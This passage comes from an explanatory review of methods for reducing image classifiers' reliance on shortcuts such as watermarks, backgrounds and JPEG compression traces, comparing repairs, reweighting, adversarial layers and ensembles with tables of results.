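Stojnić and colleagues attribute these gains to the network relying less on processing and camera traces. That may be part of the explanation, but greyscale and colour jitter also push a network to use shape, which is nearly all a sketch contains. The gain was largest on sketches and only 0.8 points on damaged photographs, where fine traces should matter most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the augmentation helps, but weak evidence that it helps by removing the traces.

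### Repairing a model that is already trained

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, and most people who use one do not have its training images, but they can still change how they use its embeddings.

Bykov and colleagues ranked the roughly 2,200 features of DenseNet-161 by how well each separated images with Chinese characters from images without them. They then left out the highest-ranked features and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256. Leaving out the top 0.5%, or about 11 features, greatly reduced how much the new class scores depended on the characters. Leaving out up to 10%, or about 220, reduced it further with no significant loss of accuracy.

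The method needs only a few hundred images with and without the mark, and no retraining of the encoder. Its success suggests that this encoder detects Chinese writing mainly with a small number of features that are not needed to classify Caltech-256 images. A trace spread over all the features would be harder to remove this way. The experiment does not show how many errors the method would prevent.

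Anders and colleagues call their two methods class artefact compensation. The augmentative version continues training after adding the artefact to images of all classes. For a visible mark, they extract its pixels z from a training image and blend them into each new picture x:

$$h(x)=a\,x+(1-a)\,z$$

where a is 1 outside the mark and lower inside it. They continued training their VGG16 network in this way for ten passes through the data. As a control, they continued training an identical network on unaltered images.

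When every validation image contained the artefact, the repaired network did much better than the control for the Chinese writing on cartons and for a pattern of puzzle pieces in the class "jigsaw puzzle". It showed little or no improvement for the garbage-truck watermark or the small Alibaba mark, which had hardly affected the network before the repair. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly fall in any of these tests.

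The projective version needs no further training of the network. It first finds a direction v in one layer's features that separates images with the artefact from images without it. It then resets each image's position along that direction to the average for clean images, z:

$$h(x)=x-v\,(v^{\top}x-v^{\top}z)$$

Suppose a layer has only two features, one for cardboard and one for writing, and a marked carton scores (5, 8). If v is the writing direction, (0, 1), and clean images average 1 along it, the result is (5, 1), which removes the writing and leaves the cardboard intact. But if cardboard and writing often occur together, the method may estimate v as (0.6, 0.8). With the same average of 1, the result is about (0, 1.3), so the repair also erases the cardboard.

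Something similar happened with "stole", a class of shawls. Some of its images have rounded corners, but those images all show the same person in the same blue stole, so no direction learned from them could separate the corners from the stole. When Anders and colleagues applied the projection at a later layer, heatmaps showed that it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole itself.

In another test on "stole", adding the direction for mannequin heads to other images lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection restored it to 0.87. This recovery was almost guaranteed, because the projection removes exactly the direction that the test had added. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use heatmaps as a further check, but heatmaps are weaker evidence than a test that inserts the artefact into real pictures.

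### The adversarial layer

Stojnić and colleagues' repair is for traces that nobody can cut out of one picture and paste into another. They add a linear layer f after the trained encoder, so that an embedding x becomes f(x), and a second linear layer h that tries to identify the image's JPEG setting from f(x). At the start, f leaves the embedding unchanged. Training alternates between two steps:

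1. Keep f fixed and train h to identify the setting.
2. Keep h fixed and train f to make the setting harder to identify.

The loss for the second step has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,L_{\text{keep}}+\beta\,L_{\text{separate}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{uniform}}$$

L<sub>keep</sub> is small when the new embedding stays close to the old one, which protects the encoder's information about objects. L<sub>separate</sub> pushes apart the embeddings of images that share a JPEG setting. L<sub>uniform</sub> is small when h gives every setting the same probability, which is no better than chance. The team set the weights α, β and γ to 40, 20 and 1, and repeated the two steps ten times.

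The labels for h require no manual annotation, because the team recompresses ImageNet photographs itself and knows which setting it used. It does not need to know how the encoder's original training images were compressed.

The layer reduced sensitivity in widely used encoders trained on captions, on class labels and without labels. Stojnić and colleagues report that these encoders' accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell from 78.2% to 77.2%, while its JPEG distraction fell from 2.7 points to 0.8. Combining the layer with the stronger augmentation lowered distraction to 0.3 points and accuracy to 76.5%. Some of the trace remained, since a classifier could still identify the JPEG setting for 24.7% of images, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

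On the out-of-distribution tests, the layer helped most for the encoders that had been most sensitive to the traces, and sometimes made results worse for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2. The layer does not train the encoder to prefer shapes, so this is better evidence that the traces themselves do harm than the augmentation result is. The mixed effect also suggests measuring an encoder's sensitivity before trying to reduce it.

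### Reweighting the training images

Reweighting keeps every image but makes some count more in training. The images form groups by label and artefact, and with N images in G groups, each image in a group of n gets the weight

$$w=\frac{N}{G\,n}$$

In the kettle audit, the weight per image is 0.83 for the 600 kettles with a badge, 1.25 for the 400 kettles without one, 2.5 for the 200 teapots with a badge, and 0.625 for the 800 teapots without one. Each group then counts as 500 images, so the badge no longer predicts the label.

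Reweighting requires knowing which images have the cue. A script can read JPEG settings from the file, but 1,000 classes and 22 settings make 22,000 groups, with only about 59 ImageNet photographs in each on average. For watermarks, someone has to label the images or train a detector. Reweighting also cannot help if a group is empty.

Some methods use a substitute for artefact labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong, on the assumption that the shortcut fails on those images. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), JTT and other well-known methods still need artefact labels, either for training or for choosing the best version of a model during validation. Every method needs some outside information, because the training data alone may not show which of two features will stay reliable, as with the pictures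 of stars and moons.

Published comparisons are also a poor guide to which method to choose. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images with land and water backgrounds, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own data.

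### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues compare most remedies to the game Whac-A-Mole, arguing that suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. To test this, they built UrbanCars, a dataset of images in which a car and a second object are pasted onto a background. A model has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their type, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country one. Independently, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

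The table gives accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set, and how far it falls when one or both cues point to the wrong label. GroupDRO is a form of reweighting that concentrates on the group with the highest error.

| Training method | Accuracy | Fall, wrong background (points) | Fall, wrong object (points) | Fall, both wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
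| GroupDRO with background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When GroupDRO had labels for only one cue, it more than doubled the damage from the other. This is probably because a model that can no longer use the background has more errors left to correct, and the object still predicts the label for 95% of the images. JTT, which doesn't use cue labels, has the same problem. Ordinary training picks up the background in the first pass through the data and shifts towards the object in the second, so the first model's mistakes reveal mainly one of the two shortcuts.

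Even the one-sided remedies helped when both cues were wrong, reducing the fall from about 69 points to 55 or 57. A developer who expects both cues to fail would still prefer them to ordinary training.

Last Layer Ensemble is Li and colleagues' own remedy. They noticed that augmentation against one shortcut can interfere with augmentation against another. Repainting photographs in the style of artworks, for example, reduces reliance on texture but can make a watermark stand out more. So they keep one shared network and train a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, plus one for unaltered images. Another layer estimates which kind of change d a new image x shows, and its estimates decide how much each last layer contributes to the score for label y:

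$$s_y(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,s_{y,d}(x)$$

On UrbanCars, the augmentations swap backgrounds and objects between the two labels. On ImageNet, they add watermarks, repaint textures and change backgrounds. The developer has to know which shortcuts exist, but not which training images contain them.

| Training of ResNet-50's last layer | Fall with watermark (points) | Rise on cartons (points) | Fall with repainted texture (points) | Fall with mismatched background (points) |
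|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark overlays | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Repainted textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Changed backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |
| The same, with equal weights for all last layers | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |

Last Layer Ensemble improved every measure, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.14 points. The last row shows that much of its success depends on recognising the kind of change, so it might not use the right layer for an unfamiliar watermark.

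The evidence that remedies backfire is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues count any increase, however small, as a stronger shortcut. The rise on cartons from 30 to 36 points comes from three of the 50 test images, and most of the other increases are half a point or less. The effects on UrbanCars are large, but its two cues are unusually strong and its images are artificial collages.

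Watermarks and backgrounds can also compete when both are present from the start. *MiMu* (2025) added watermarks to ImageNet-9, a smaller dataset with nine broad classes, and found that networks then relied less on the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* links the Whac-A-Mole effect to the fact that any set of edits changes only some of the shortcuts in real data. If the edits covered every shortcut, networks would have only the object left to learn from.

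Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite pattern for invisible traces, which they say contradicts Li and colleagues. They trained an adversarial layer only against JPEG settings, but for ResNet-50 it also reduced the distraction caused by resizing from 4.2 points to 2.3, and that caused by camera type from 3.5 to 2.3.

The two results probably do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of cue. A network can stop using a forest road as a cue and still use a cow, but it seems to detect compression, resizing and camera traces with shared features.

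GroupDRO and JTT still train the model to predict the training labels, so it benefits from learning any shortcut that remains. The adversarial layer is trained without object labels, only to remove information about the JPEG setting while staying close to the old embedding, so its training does not encourage it to strengthen a background or watermark cue. The stronger augmentation was used in training on labels, but it disturbed colour and fine detail together, so the model could not easily replace one trace with another.

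A direct test would apply the adversarial layer to a ResNet-50 and measure the network's reliance on watermarks and backgrounds before and after. Neither team did this, so it would be unwise to assume that removing compression traces leaves visible shortcuts unchanged.

### When the remedy removes useful information

A model that ignores colour cannot be misled by colour errors, but it also loses colour as a useful cue. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) points out that ordinary colour jitter suits tasks where colour is irrelevant, such as recognising a type of car, but harms those where it matters, such as recognising birds or vegetables. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour jitter in training left less colour information in the embeddings and made them worse for classifying flowers and food.

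*Planckian Jitter* proposes a milder change that imitates real differences in lighting, such as the shift from daylight to a warm lamp. A tomato may look more orange or more bluish, but never green. This should suit datasets where the lighting predicts the label. It would probably do little against swapped colour channels, because no ordinary lamp produces the resulting colours.

Blur also removes useful information where fine texture defines the class. ImageNet has classes for velvet and wool, and a strong blur that hides compression marks could also hide the difference between them. Stojnić and colleagues found that blur lowered accuracy only slightly on ImageNet as a whole, but a large loss in two of its 1,000 classes would barely change that average. The problem is more extreme for detectors of AI-generated images, which may rely mainly on fine traces in the image.

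Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) found that colour jitter helped most classes but harmed a significant number. In a set of flower photographs, random cropping and resizing raised average accuracy by 2% but made some species harder to recognise. The errors were often confusions between closely related classes. Anyone who adds augmentation to remove a shortcut should compare each class's accuracy before and after, on images without the artefact.
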